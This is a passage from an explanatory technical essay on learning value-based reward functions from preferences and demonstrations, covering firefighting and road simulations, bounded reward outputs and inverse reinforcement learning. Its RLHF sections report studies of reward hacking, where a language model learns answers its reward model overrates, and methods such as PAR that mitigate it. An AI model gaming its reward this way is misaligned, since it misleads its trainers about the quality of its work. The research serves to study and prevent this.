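
Their only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, so the spurious weight on fuel disappears. Suppose each trajectory's feature totals, followed by a 1, form one row of a matrix with k + 1 rows and columns. The trajectories are "well-chosen" if this matrix has full rank, which means that no column is a linear combination of the others.

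The firefighting simulation cannot meet this condition. Because its features are in one-hot form, exactly one input in each feature's group is on at every step. Over 50 steps, the inputs for "equipment ready" and "equipment not ready" must add up to 50:

| Run | Steps with equipment ready | Steps with equipment not ready | Final column |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 1 |

The first two columns always add up to 50 times the last one, whatever runs the researchers choose. Rewards of 0.7 for ready and 0.4 for not ready therefore fit as well as 0.6 and 0.3. The first pair gives totals of 29 and 23, and the second gives 24 and 18, so the gap is 6 both times. The same is true of the groups for fire intensity, occupancy, knowledge and health.

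Most of this ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't change the reward. For example, adding 0.1 to every fire-intensity weight and subtracting 0.1 from both equipment weights leaves the reward for every state-action pair the same. The remaining ambiguity is a constant shift in the reward at each step, which comparisons between runs of equal length cannot detect. In this simulation, a final layer rules out this shift by limiting the output to between −1 and 1, since the true scores already reach both limits. Comparing runs of different lengths would also expose the shift, but the full-rank condition would still fail because the groups would still have equal sums.

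A more basic problem with applying Proposition 3 to fires is that their rewards are not weighted sums of the features. How professional an action such as evacuating is depends on the fire intensity, and an action becomes pointless only in certain states. The paper acknowledges that people usually don't know in advance whether a reward is linear or which trajectories to compare, and that real datasets should be much larger than k + 1.

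### Results on roads and fires

The experiments used far more data than the theoretical minimum. For each value, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of firefighting runs from a pool of 9,000 runs, and 7,000 pairs of road trips from a pool of 2,500 trips. The simulated agents acted at random 80% of the time and otherwise chose the action that best served the value, so the data included many poor trajectories and some good ones. The team repeated the experiments with ten random seeds.

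For firefighting, the model was a neural network with three hidden layers of 50, 100 and 50 units. The road model had only three weights, for fuel, comfort cost and time, which had to be positive and add up to 1. The correct solution for each value put all the weight on one of these features.

The team then drew 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and checked whether the learned rewards ranked them in the same order as the true ones, counting totals within 0.04 of each other as ties. They repeated the check with different value weights:

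| Setting | Weights tested | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | Proximity only | 98.7% |
| Fires | Four mixtures | 98.7% to 99.4% |
| Fires | Professionalism only | 99.5% |
| Roads | All ten combinations | 100% |

The mixtures are the most informative rows, because accuracy on them would drop if the values had been learned on different scales. It is as good as on single values, so the graded labels worked as the theory predicts. The perfect score on roads is less impressive, because the model only had to find which of three columns to use. The firefighting network had to learn rules that combine several features, and its scores for individual state-action pairs were visibly less exact.

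A formula computed all the labels from the true rewards, so they contained no human error. The manuscript version of the firefighting simulation has 1,200 states and seven actions, which makes 8,400 state-action pairs, each with a score to learn. Learning one value's scores took about 10,000 comparisons, each between two runs of 50 steps. An expert who needed a minute per comparison would take about 167 hours. The researchers call the need for expert time the method's main drawback and suggest active learning, in which the program selects the most informative pairs for the expert to compare. They have tried a related method with yes-or-no preferences on real data, but only for single decisions, not for sequences of actions.

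### Ratings instead of graded labels

Few experts could say that one route is "0.574 better" than another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest instead asking people to rate each trajectory, for example from 1 to 5, and using the ratings in the formula in place of the true totals. A one-point difference then gives a label of 0.731, and a four-point difference gives 0.982.

Ratings in whole points are too coarse to compare the two routes. Suppose efficiency has a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, and a rater prefers the highway by one point on sustainability. If the rater gives the city one point more on efficiency, the combined result is 2 × 1 − 1 = +1, and the city wins. If the efficiency ratings are equal, the result is −1, and the highway wins. The true gap of 0.3 lies between these two answers. Averaging over several raters could come closer, since mean ratings of 3.8 and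 3.5 differ by exactly 0.3.

The rating scale also sets the multiplier for each value. Moving from a 5-point to a 10-point scale roughly doubles the differences between ratings, so raters need to use the same scale in the same way for every value. A point of comfort would have to mean as much as a point of safety, which is hard to ensure when raters are supposed to judge one value at a time.

The paper also mentions combining many people's yes-or-no answers into a consensus label. This works if disagreement reflects how close the two trips are. But if everyone can see from a clock that the city route is slightly faster, they will all choose it, and the label will be 1 even though the gap is small. The share of votes measures how sure people are about which trip is better, which can be a poor guide to how much the difference matters.

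### What people judge when they compare

The method also assumes that people compare trajectories by their total reward. Knox and colleagues dispute this for short segments of behaviour. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another car scrapes a wall and escapes a worse crash. The first has the higher total so far, because only the second has lost reward for touching the wall. Most people would probably still say the second drove better.

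They propose that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how much worse its actions were than the best ones available. When each action has one certain outcome,

segment regret = V(start) − [total reward in the segment + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that an agent can still collect from a state. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step and is five steps from its goal, so V(start) = −5. Two steps towards the goal cost 2 points and leave three to go, which gives a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away also cost 2 points but leave seven to go, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. By total reward the two segments are equal, and the predicted preference is 50%. By regret, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98% of answers will favour the steps towards the goal.

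To test this, the team taught people the rewards in a delivery game and asked them to compare pairs of three-step segments. The dataset has 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On answers held out from fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving people's answers a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, as a geometric average. The regret model clearly fits better, but most of the variation in the answers remains unexplained. Rewards learned from these preferences with either model led to near-optimal behaviour when there was enough data. With little data, those learned with the regret model did so more often.

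The two models agree when both trajectories start in the same state, end in the same state and have outcomes that are certain. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives this as a reason for comparing full trajectories in its experiments. However, a judgement about a full trajectory gives little indication of which steps were good or bad. Two complete routes from home to work would meet the conditions for agreement, but the firefighting runs would not, because they stop after 50 steps wherever the firefighter is. This did not affect the 2026 results, because the computer calculated the labels from total reward, but it would if firefighters supplied them.

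One weakness of regret is that people need to know what the best action would have been. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person who wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, may prefer a move to the left. A learner that assumes the person knows the map will conclude that something valuable is on the left. Their alternative adds the person's own estimate of future reward to the reward so far, and learns that estimate separately from the reward. They prove that under certain conditions this recovers the person's goals even when the person's beliefs are wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) adopts the same model of choice, and *SP3O* (2026) proposes another that also accounts for the future but assumes less knowledge than regret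 does.

The way people judge can also be changed. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same kind of delivery game and found that showing people each segment's total reward or its regret, or training them to calculate one of these, moved their answers towards that measure. People asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" gave answers closer to total reward than people asked which path they preferred. Asking which path showed better decision-making moved answers slightly towards regret, but the change was not statistically significant. Each of these groups had only nine people. In one of the experiments, untrained people's answers fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted total reward, which supports the earlier finding about how people judge by default.

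*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the regret view to language models. It argues that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by where they expect it to lead, and reports that training on this assumption improved results on mathematics and human preference benchmarks, though these improvements are only indirect evidence about how people judge.

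For named values, the best model may depend on the value. Efficiency is close to a total, because minutes add up. Judging which run was more professional seems to be more about decisions, so regret may fit it better. Comfort may fit neither model. Psychologists have found that people tend to remember an experience by its most intense moment and its end, which is called the peak-end rule. *PREFAB* uses this rule to decide which moments people should label. A ride with ten small jolts of −0.1 has a worse total than a ride with one violent jolt of −0.8, but a passenger may remember the second as less comfortable. To match the passenger's answer, a learner that adds up rewards would have to give the violent jolt a larger penalty than all ten small ones combined.

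## Why is the reward model's output kept within fixed limits?

A neural network normally ends in a weighted sum, which can be any number. When people only say which of two trips was better, their answers don't show whether a perfect action should score 1 or 1,000. Designers therefore often add an *output layer*, a final function that turns the weighted sum, z, into a score within chosen limits.

The researchers behind the road and firefighting experiments have used four different output layers:

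| Task | Output layer | Formula | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting | Tanh | (exp(z) − exp(−z)) / (exp(z) + exp(−z)) | Between −1 and 1 |
| Roads | Weighted sum with softmax weights | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, where wᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + exp(u₃)) | Between the lowest and highest of the three features |
| Train routes | Negative softplus | −log(1 + exp(z)) | Below 0 |
| Driving | Clamp | z, cut off at −100 and 100 | From −100 to 100 |

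Every true score in the firefighting simulation lies between −1 and 1, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used tanh, an S-shaped function with the same limits. It turns a z of 0 into 0, 1 into 0.76 and 2 into 0.96. They say tanh keeps the learned scores on the original scale.

In the road model, softmax keeps the three weights positive and makes them add up to 1, whatever u₁, u₂ and u₃ are. Together with the scaling of the features, this keeps the scores for different values on similar scales, which is the researchers' stated reason for doing it.

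Softmax can also make up for missing data. In the two-feature example of the previous section, a single comparison gave the equation 0.3a − 0.8b = 0.3, which could not determine both weights. Softmax also requires a and b to add up to 1, which leaves only the correct solution, a = 1 and b = 0. But this requirement does harm when the true weights don't add up to 1. If the true reward were −2 × time, the true gap between the routes would be 0.6, and no permitted weights could produce a gap above 0.3.

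*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) used a Swiss dataset in which 388 people each chose between two train routes nine times. A separate network for each of three values (time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort) scored a route from its travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. The score is the negative of softplus applied to the network's raw output, z. Softplus is a smooth function that is always positive, so the score is always below 0. This suits values that measure a burden on the traveller, since no route can do better than impose none. A good route's score flattens out towards 0, so a z of −3 gives −0.05. A poor route's score is close to −z and has no lower limit, so a z of 3 gives −3.05.

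In the driving task, a simulated car has to reach its destination, respect pedestrians and avoid bumpy ground. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues left the network's output unbounded and then cut it off at 100 and −100 to avoid overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the computer to store. The Bradley-Terry formula uses exponentials, and exp(89) already exceeds the largest number in the common 32-bit format. The limits are therefore a numerical precaution, not a judgement about how much safety is worth. They don't fully prevent overflow, because with this task's discount factor of 0.99, the total for a long trip could still reach almost 10,000.

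### What a limit can settle

Limits matter most when each label records only which option in a pair is preferred and the model can rank every pair correctly. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. It never reaches zero, so without limits, training keeps pushing the scores further apart for as long as it runs.

This situation arose in the train study. The researchers derived the labels for each value from simple rules, such as that a shorter trip is more time-efficient, and the learned scores reproduced every label in all ten runs. Negative softplus can't stop the scores from spreading here, because it has no lower limit. Instead, the training procedure gradually reduced the emphasis on these labels whenever the model matched its best performance so far in ranking them.

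Limiting the output on both sides stops its growth but doesn't recover the right gaps between scores. Take three firefighting actions with true professionalism scores of 1.0 (updating poor knowledge), 0.8 (containing a fire) and −1.0 (a pointless action). Experts compare each pair and say only which action is better. To lower the loss, the learner pushes the best action towards 1 and the worst towards −1. The errors on the middle action pull it equally in both directions, so containing a fire ends up at 0, halfway between the best and the worst, when it should be close to the best. Graded labels would avoid this error.

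Another way to stop the growth is *label smoothing*, which makes the labels less extreme. In their work on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues replaced labels of 0 and 1 with 0.1 and 0.9. The loss on a pair is then lowest at a gap of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so training doesn't keep pushing the scores apart without limit. However, it pushes every clear preference toward the same gap of 2.2, whether the difference between the trips is slight or enormous.

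Comparisons between runs of equal length cannot detect a constant added to the score at every step. Limiting the scores on both sides, as tanh does in the firefighting simulation, can also rule out such a shift, because the shifted scores would not all fit between the limits. This works only if the true scores reach both limits and the training data include examples of both. If the true scores ran from −0.8 to 0.6, any shift between −0.2 and +0.4 would still fit between tanh's limits of −1 and 1, and the total for a 50-step run could be wrong by as much as 20.

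Shared limits also give the value weights a clearer meaning. If the reward for each value spans the full range from −1 to 1, "efficiency counts twice as much as comfort" means that going from the worst action to the best matters twice as much for efficiency as for comfort. The shared scale is only a convention, however. The worst outcome for comfort may be a bumpy road and the worst for safety a death, yet both score −1, so the weights have to account for the difference in severity.

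### What a limit costs

The designer has to know the range in advance. This was easy in the firefighting simulation because the true scores were in a table. Nobody has such a table for real people, and setting the range too narrow can reverse a decision.

Suppose a driver at a junction can wait or cut across the traffic. The true safety scores are 4 apart, but the safety model uses tanh, so its scores can be at most 2 apart. The learner gets as close as it can by moving them almost to the limits:

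| Action | Efficiency | True safety | Learned safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cut across | 1 | −4 | −1 |

The driver gives efficiency a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. With the true scores, waiting totals −1.5 and cutting across −2.5, so the driver waits. With the learned scores, waiting totals −0.5 and cutting across +0.5, so an agent acting for this driver cuts across. As with bare answers, a test that checks only safety rankings would miss the error.

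The narrow range also distorts smaller gaps that would fit within it. For example, a third action, creeping forward, might have a true safety score of −1. If the learner fits exact graded labels for all three pairs, creeping forward ends up at about 0.57. The gap between it and waiting shrinks from 1 to 0.43, and the gap between it and cutting across shrinks from 3 to 1.57.

Rescaling all of a value's scores is safer than squeezing them. If the designer halves every safety score, all the gaps fit within the limits, and doubling the safety weight restores the original trade-off. A learner that later infers the weights from behaviour could find this larger weight. No weight can repair the squeezed scores, because the three gaps have shrunk by different factors. A designer who suspects the range is too narrow can also widen it, for example by using 2 × tanh(z), which allows scores up to 4 apart.

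For single decisions, limiting the reward model's output also limits how strong a preference it can predict. A tanh output stays between -1 and 1, so two scores differ by less than 2, and Bradley-Terry converts a gap of 2 into a probability of about 88%. Such a model could never predict that 98% of people would prefer waiting. The firefighting model avoids this problem because it adds up scores over 50 steps, so the totals for two runs can differ by almost 100. A limit of 1 would be much more restrictive in a reward model for a language model, which usually gives one score to a whole answer.

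Tanh has another drawback, which is that it never quite reaches its limits. By the printed rules, about 60% of the 2,000 state-action pairs in the firefighting simulation have a true professionalism score of exactly 1 or −1. To get closer to these scores, the network has to push z further from zero, where the curve is almost flat:

| z | tanh(z) | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.42 |
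| 2 | 0.964 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

This flattening is called *saturation*. Gradient descent multiplies each correction by the slope, so the same error moves z about 100 times less at z = 3 than at z = 0. That hardly matters if the true score is 1, because 0.995 is close enough, but it slows the correction of wrong scores. For example, a network that has learned to give every evacuation a z of 3 will be slow to learn that evacuating an empty building should score −1.

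A clamp is more abrupt because its slope is 1 inside the limits and 0 outside them. So an output of 101 gets no correction from its own error, and can change only when training on other examples changes shared weights.

In the firefighting experiment the damage was probably small, since the learned rewards ranked nearly all the test pairs correctly. The results do not separate the effect of tanh from that of the complicated scoring rules. One simple remedy would be to use 1.1 × tanh(z), which reaches 1 at a z of about 1.5, where the slope is still 0.19. The drawback is that the reward for each step could shift by up to 0.1 without leaving the range.

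### Limiting the reward during language-model training

A designer can also leave the reward model unbounded and limit its scores before an agent trains on them. Researchers have studied this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the agent is a language model. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, and the language model then trains to write answers that score higher. If training goes too far, the language model can find answers that the reward model overrates, which is a form of reward hacking.

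Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared ways of transforming the score to prevent this. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the sigmoid function:

training reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

Here r is the reward model's score for the new answer, and r_ref is its score for an answer to the same prompt by the reference model, the language model before reinforcement learning. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the probability, according to the Bradley-Terry model, that the new answer beats the reference answer. By default the method averages over ten reference answers, but the researchers found one was enough.

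The method follows two principles: the training reward should have limits, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Training starts with a copy of the reference model, so r − r_ref starts near 0, where the sigmoid is steepest. Increasing r − r_ref from 0 to 2 raises the training reward by 0.38, from 0.5 to 0.88, while increasing it from 4 to 6 raises the reward by less than 0.02. Fu and colleagues argue that improvements at low scores are relatively safe to pursue, while high scores are more open to hacking.

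The researchers' argument for limits concerns the *critic*, a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, uses these predictions to determine whether an answer went better or worse than expected. Very large rewards make prediction harder, and the critic's errors then lead to erratic changes in the language model. The researchers prove that if the reward for each step is smaller than 1 in absolute value, the variance of the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With the γ of 0.999 in their experiments, this bound is one million, so the theorem explains little by itself. The simpler fact that a number always between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25 supports the argument better.

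The main experiment used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, trained on about 33,000 examples. The reward model picked the better answer in about 70% of test pairs. During training, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the new answers with those of the reference model, seeing each pair in both orders. When the raw score was used as the reward, the score kept rising while the new answers' win rate fell. Capping the reward reduced this effect, as did a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model.

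To test the second principle, the researchers also shifted a sigmoid to the right, so it started out almost 700 times less steep than PAR's. The model improved slowly at first and began to hack the reward later.

They then evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The table shows how often answers beat the reference model's after one pass through the training data, with a correction for length:

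| Training reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Reference model, no reinforcement learning | 50.0% |
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Raw score, clipped one standard deviation from its running mean | 0.0% |
| Log of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

A limit has to stay fixed to be useful. The clipped score's upper limit rises with the running mean of the language model's scores, which probably explains why clipping did no better than the raw score.

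Rescaling also limits the reward, but without the S-shaped curve, and it still comes within four percentage points of PAR. The evidence for limiting the reward is therefore stronger than the evidence for using a particular curve.

In 2024, Zihao Wang and others proposed the log of a sigmoid as a transformation. Its curve is the mirror image of the one in the train study, with an upper limit of 0 and no lower limit. This version had a lower win rate, but it also used a higher reference point, the 85th percentile of the reference answers' estimated scores, so the result does not prove that a lower limit is necessary.

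The contrast between 0.1% and 70.8% overstates PAR's benefit to someone who monitors training and stops in time. All the methods in the table trained for the same length of time, and the raw score did so badly because the model trained on it had collapsed by the end. The researchers say that PAR does little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. Its main advantage is that the model stays good for longer, so the exact moment of stopping matters less.

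They also tested PAR with PPO on a second dataset, HH-RLHF, using four base models and GPT-5-nano as the judge. With the raw score, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama3.1-8B also collapsed. With PAR, both trained stably, and Llama's win rate stayed above 60%. Gemma2-2B declined more gradually with the raw score and kept improving with PAR. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with either reward, so the benefit depends on the model. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward signal, already worked well on this kind of data.

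To check the judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers themselves. One preferred the PAR-trained model's answers in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. They agreed with the judge on about three quarters of the pairs, and with each other on 78%.

### Limiting the model or limiting the training signal

Limiting the reward model's output affects what the model can learn from people's comparisons. If the range is too narrow, the learned scores themselves are distorted, as in the junction example. PAR leaves the reward model unchanged, so the original scores are still available for tests. A higher score always gives a higher training reward against the same reference answer, so the ranking of answers to a prompt stays the same.

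In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) describe each answer by a set of hidden factors and multiply the strength of each factor by its importance. Neither number can be negative, so the score never falls below zero. They also encourage the reward model to use few factors, so that it relies less on incidental features such as an answer's length, and they report less reward hacking as a result. The lower limit alone could not achieve this, because adding a large enough number to every score would remove negative scores without changing any of the reward model's predictions. The scores also have no upper limit, so a language model can still be trained towards ever higher ones.

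### Does levelling off hide real differences?

The obvious objection to PAR is that it gives very good answers almost the same reward. An answer with a lead of 4 over the reference gets a training reward of 0.982, and one with a lead of 6 gets 0.9975. If the second answer really is much better, training does little to make the language model favor it over the first.

How much the difference between two answers with large leads still affects the policy depends on the rest of the training setup. RLHF usually includes a penalty for making an answer more probable than it was under the reference model. In the main experiment, this penalty was 0.005 times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's new probability and its probability under the reference model. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of one answer over another by exp(difference in reward /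 0.005). For leads of 6 and 4, this factor is about 22, so the policy still clearly favours the better answer. For leads of 10 and 8, it is only 1.06, so the difference has practically no effect. A stronger penalty or a reward model with larger scores would make differences disappear sooner.

Levelling off the reward would do more harm if the reward model were more reliable at high scores. With a model that is right on only 70% of pairs, many differences between high scores are probably errors, and ignoring them does little harm. Fu and colleagues tested only dialogue and do not establish how quickly the reward should level off.

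PAR had a smaller effect with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The researchers take this as support for their view that PAR works partly by stabilising the critic. The effect may also be smaller because GRPO partly reverses the levelling off. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation. With two answers, this always gives +1 and −1, whether the rewards were 6 and 4 or 0.9975 and 0.982.

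Levelling off also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose one way of answering always has a lead of 2, while another has a lead of 0 half the time and 6 the other half. The second has the higher average lead, 3 against 2, but its average training reward under PAR is only 0.75, against 0.88 for the first, so training favours the first. This may be desirable in an assistant, but it changes the goal as well as stabilising training.

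PAR uses a single reward model. If it used a separate one for each value, it would matter whether the sigmoid was applied before or after adding the scores. Suppose one bad answer scores 2 on helpfulness and −10 on safety, and another scores 0 and −4. With equal weights, the raw totals are −8 and −4, so the second answer is better. Applying a sigmoid after adding keeps that order. Applying it to each score first gives totals of 0.88 and 0.52, so the far more dangerous answer ranks higher, because the sigmoid maps safety scores of −10 and −4 both to nearly 0. The log of a sigmoid has no lower limit, so applying it to each score keeps the original order, with totals of −10.1 and −4.7.

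## How are the weights a person gives to values inferred from behaviour?

Separate reward models for efficiency, sustainability and comfort can score any trip on each value, but they don't show how much each value matters to a particular traveller. Few people could say how many minutes they would trade for a litre of fuel, but their choices give some evidence of it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that such choices are good and infers the reward function behind them. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead takes the reward function as given and looks for good behaviour.

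*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. The set always contains many functions, including a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour because every policy then earns the same. This ambiguity matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know an expert's priorities, but it may not matter for imitation. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) shows that an agent can perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function.

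### What the best choice leaves open

In the three-action example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a person always picks the best action. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 fit this behaviour as well as rewards of 3, 1 and 2, so the order of the other two actions stays unknown.

The problem is smaller for value weights, because the score of each action on each value is known and only one number per value is missing. In the earlier fire of intensity 3, for example, a firefighter who looks only one step ahead and always contains the fire must have a weight on professionalism between 0.67 and 0.78. Even this narrow range does not determine how the firefighter ranks the rejected actions. At a weight of 0.68, evacuating comes second, aggressive suppression third and updating knowledge fourth, but at 0.77 this order is reversed.

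### From frequencies to weights

Real people are less consistent than this, and their inconsistency is useful. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed their method for driving data, which they describe as noisy and imperfect. Instead of a single best trip, the method looks for a probability for every possible trip. These probabilities must give the same average score on each value as the person's real trips. Many sets of probabilities do, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the derivation, which leads to

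P(τ) = exp(R_w(τ)) / Z(w)

where R_w(τ) is the total reward of trip τ under weights w, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(R_w) over all possible trips. With only two trips to choose from, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose a driver gives efficiency a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, and chooses among the three routes from earlier sections. The learner doesn't know these weights and starts by guessing 1 for both.

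| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Driver's choices | Learner's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | 36.8% | 28.1% |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 44.9% | 46.4% |
| Country | −2.4 | −1.5 | 18.3% | 25.5% |

The driver's trips average −2.04 on efficiency, and the predicted trips average −2.09. The driver does better on efficiency than predicted, so the weight on efficiency should rise. On sustainability the averages are −1.55 and −1.50, so that weight should fall. Each weight changes by the driver's average minus the predicted average, times a learning rate. With a rate of 1, the new weights are about 1.05 for efficiency and 0.95 for sustainability. After enough repetitions they reach 2 and 1, the only weights that reproduce all three percentages.

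In this model, the ratio of the weights represents a driver's priorities, and their overall size represents how consistently the driver follows them. A driver with weights of 20 and 10 ranks the routes in the same order but takes the highway 88% of the time.

### The algorithm for longer tasks

A road network has too many possible trips to list, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues work with single steps:

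1. Guess a weight for each value and combine the value rewards into one reward for each state-action pair.
2. Compute a policy for that reward. The procedure, soft value iteration, gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of the total reward expected to follow from it.
3. Follow this policy forward to find how often, on average, it visits each state-action pair.
4. Compare these visits with the person's. If the policy visits a pair too often, lower the weights in proportion to the pair's value scores. If it visits the pair too rarely, raise them in the same way.

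The learner repeats steps 2 to 4 until the visits match. Comparing visits gives the same update as comparing average scores, because a trip's score is the sum of the scores of the pairs it visits.

The algorithm adapts *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which sends the difference in visits back through a neural network as an error signal. The 2026 version replaces that network with a single layer that has one weight per value, so the learned weights are easy to interpret.

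A model in which the agent chooses step by step also avoids a flaw in the formula for whole trips. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that the formula holds only where each action has one certain outcome. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the formula makes lucky trips more probable because they earn more, as if the agent could choose how chance events turn out.

### Firefighters: almost perfect recovery

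The researchers simulated firefighters with six different weightings of professionalism and proximity. The firefighters chose their actions at random, with probabilities from soft value iteration. With the true value rewards, the algorithm recovered every weight to three decimals. With the learned value rewards, which contained small errors, no weight was off by more than 0.002. The resulting reward function also ranked more than 99% of random pairs of runs correctly, including poor runs that the simulated firefighters were unlikely to produce.

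These conditions were very favourable because the learner used the same model of random choice as the simulated firefighters and calculated exact average visits from their actual policies. An observer of real people would have to estimate those averages from a sample of runs.

In the published averages, moving all the weight from proximity to professionalism raises the average professionalism score of a 50-step run by only 0.63, from 4.26 to 4.89. When the researchers sampled 1,000 runs per policy, the average typically varied by about 0.04 between repetitions. A learner that relied on the professionalism scores from 1,000 runs, which is more than most real firefighters will ever supply, could therefore misjudge a weight by about 0.06 (0.04/0.63), or 30 times the largest reported error.

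### Roads: the right routes for the wrong reasons

The simulated drivers in the Shanghai network always took the route that scored best under their weights. The algorithm reproduced their behaviour exactly in every repetition, except where routes tied, but it did not always find their weights. The table gives five of the ten cases, with weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Learned weights | Pairs of trips ranked correctly |
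|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |

The first driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about comfort and not at all about sustainability. But the learned weights for this driver are almost equal for efficiency and comfort, and sustainability gets about 15% of the total.

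Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute such errors to correlation between values. Driving on fast roads tends to use less fuel, so a route that is good for efficiency is often good for sustainability too. If any two routes differed by the same amount d on both values, the two values would together contribute w₁d + w₂d = (w₁ + w₂)d to the choice between those routes. Only the sum of the two weights would then affect behaviour, and the learner could divide that sum between them in any way. In the experiment, most of the misplaced weight moved between these two values.

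Correlation is probably only part of the explanation. Across the six road types, the assumed rates for fuel and time have a correlation of only about 0.3, although longer roads take more of both. The drivers' perfect consistency also limits what can be learned about their weights. In the three-route example, a driver who takes the highway every time could have any efficiency weight from zero to about 2.7 times the sustainability weight. An occasional trip through the city would narrow this range.

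One of the drivers in the first and fourth rows ignores sustainability, and the other weights all three values equally. Their trips still have practically the same average scores: −6.80 for sustainability, −8.99 for comfort and −4.82 for efficiency. An observer with only these averages could not tell the two drivers apart.

The error is harmless when predicting routes on the same map, but it could matter if the map changed. Suppose a new road saves one unit of time but uses four extra units of fuel, with no difference in comfort. The first driver would take it, for a gain of 0.67. The learned weights give the road a value of 0.447 − 4 × 0.148 = −0.145, so an agent acting for this driver would avoid it. Learned weights are therefore safer to use as a summary of past choices than as a statement of someone's priorities, at least until the person has faced choices in which the values favour different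 options.

The inferred weights can also be wrong because people's behaviour depends on more than their values. *Data for IRL*, a forum post on the data that inverse reinforcement learning needs, lists false beliefs, temptation and social norms among the causes. A driver who takes the city route because they have never heard of the highway would appear to value efficiency more than 2.7 times as much as sustainability. A sceptical commenter on the post calls poor planning and missing knowledge the central obstacles, and expects comparisons to work better than observed behaviour.

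### Adding questions to demonstrations

A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for an informative choice to come up. It could ask the driver about a fast road that uses a lot of fuel. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022), an early system of this kind, combines demonstrations with questions. It first learns a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. It then learns how to weight these rewards by showing one person pairs of trajectories and asking which is better.

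MORAL keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights rather than a single guess. Each answer makes some weights more probable and others less, according to the Bradley-Terry model. Between questions, the agent trains on the average weights. To choose a question, the system samples pairs from the agent's recent behaviour and estimates how much of the distribution each possible answer would rule out. It then asks about the pair whose less informative answer would rule out the most. If nearly all plausible weights predict the same answer for a pair, asking about it is of little use, because that answer would barely change the distribution.

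In one test of MORAL, an agent on a small grid could rescue six people or spend time at a fire extinguisher. A simulated expert always preferred to save more people and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40 on firefighting. An agent that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons, using Christiano and colleagues' method, saved 5.62 people but scored only 12 on firefighting. MORAL had an advantage because it also used 50 demonstrations and a handwritten reward for firefighting. The other agent's larger number of comparisons was meant to make up for this.

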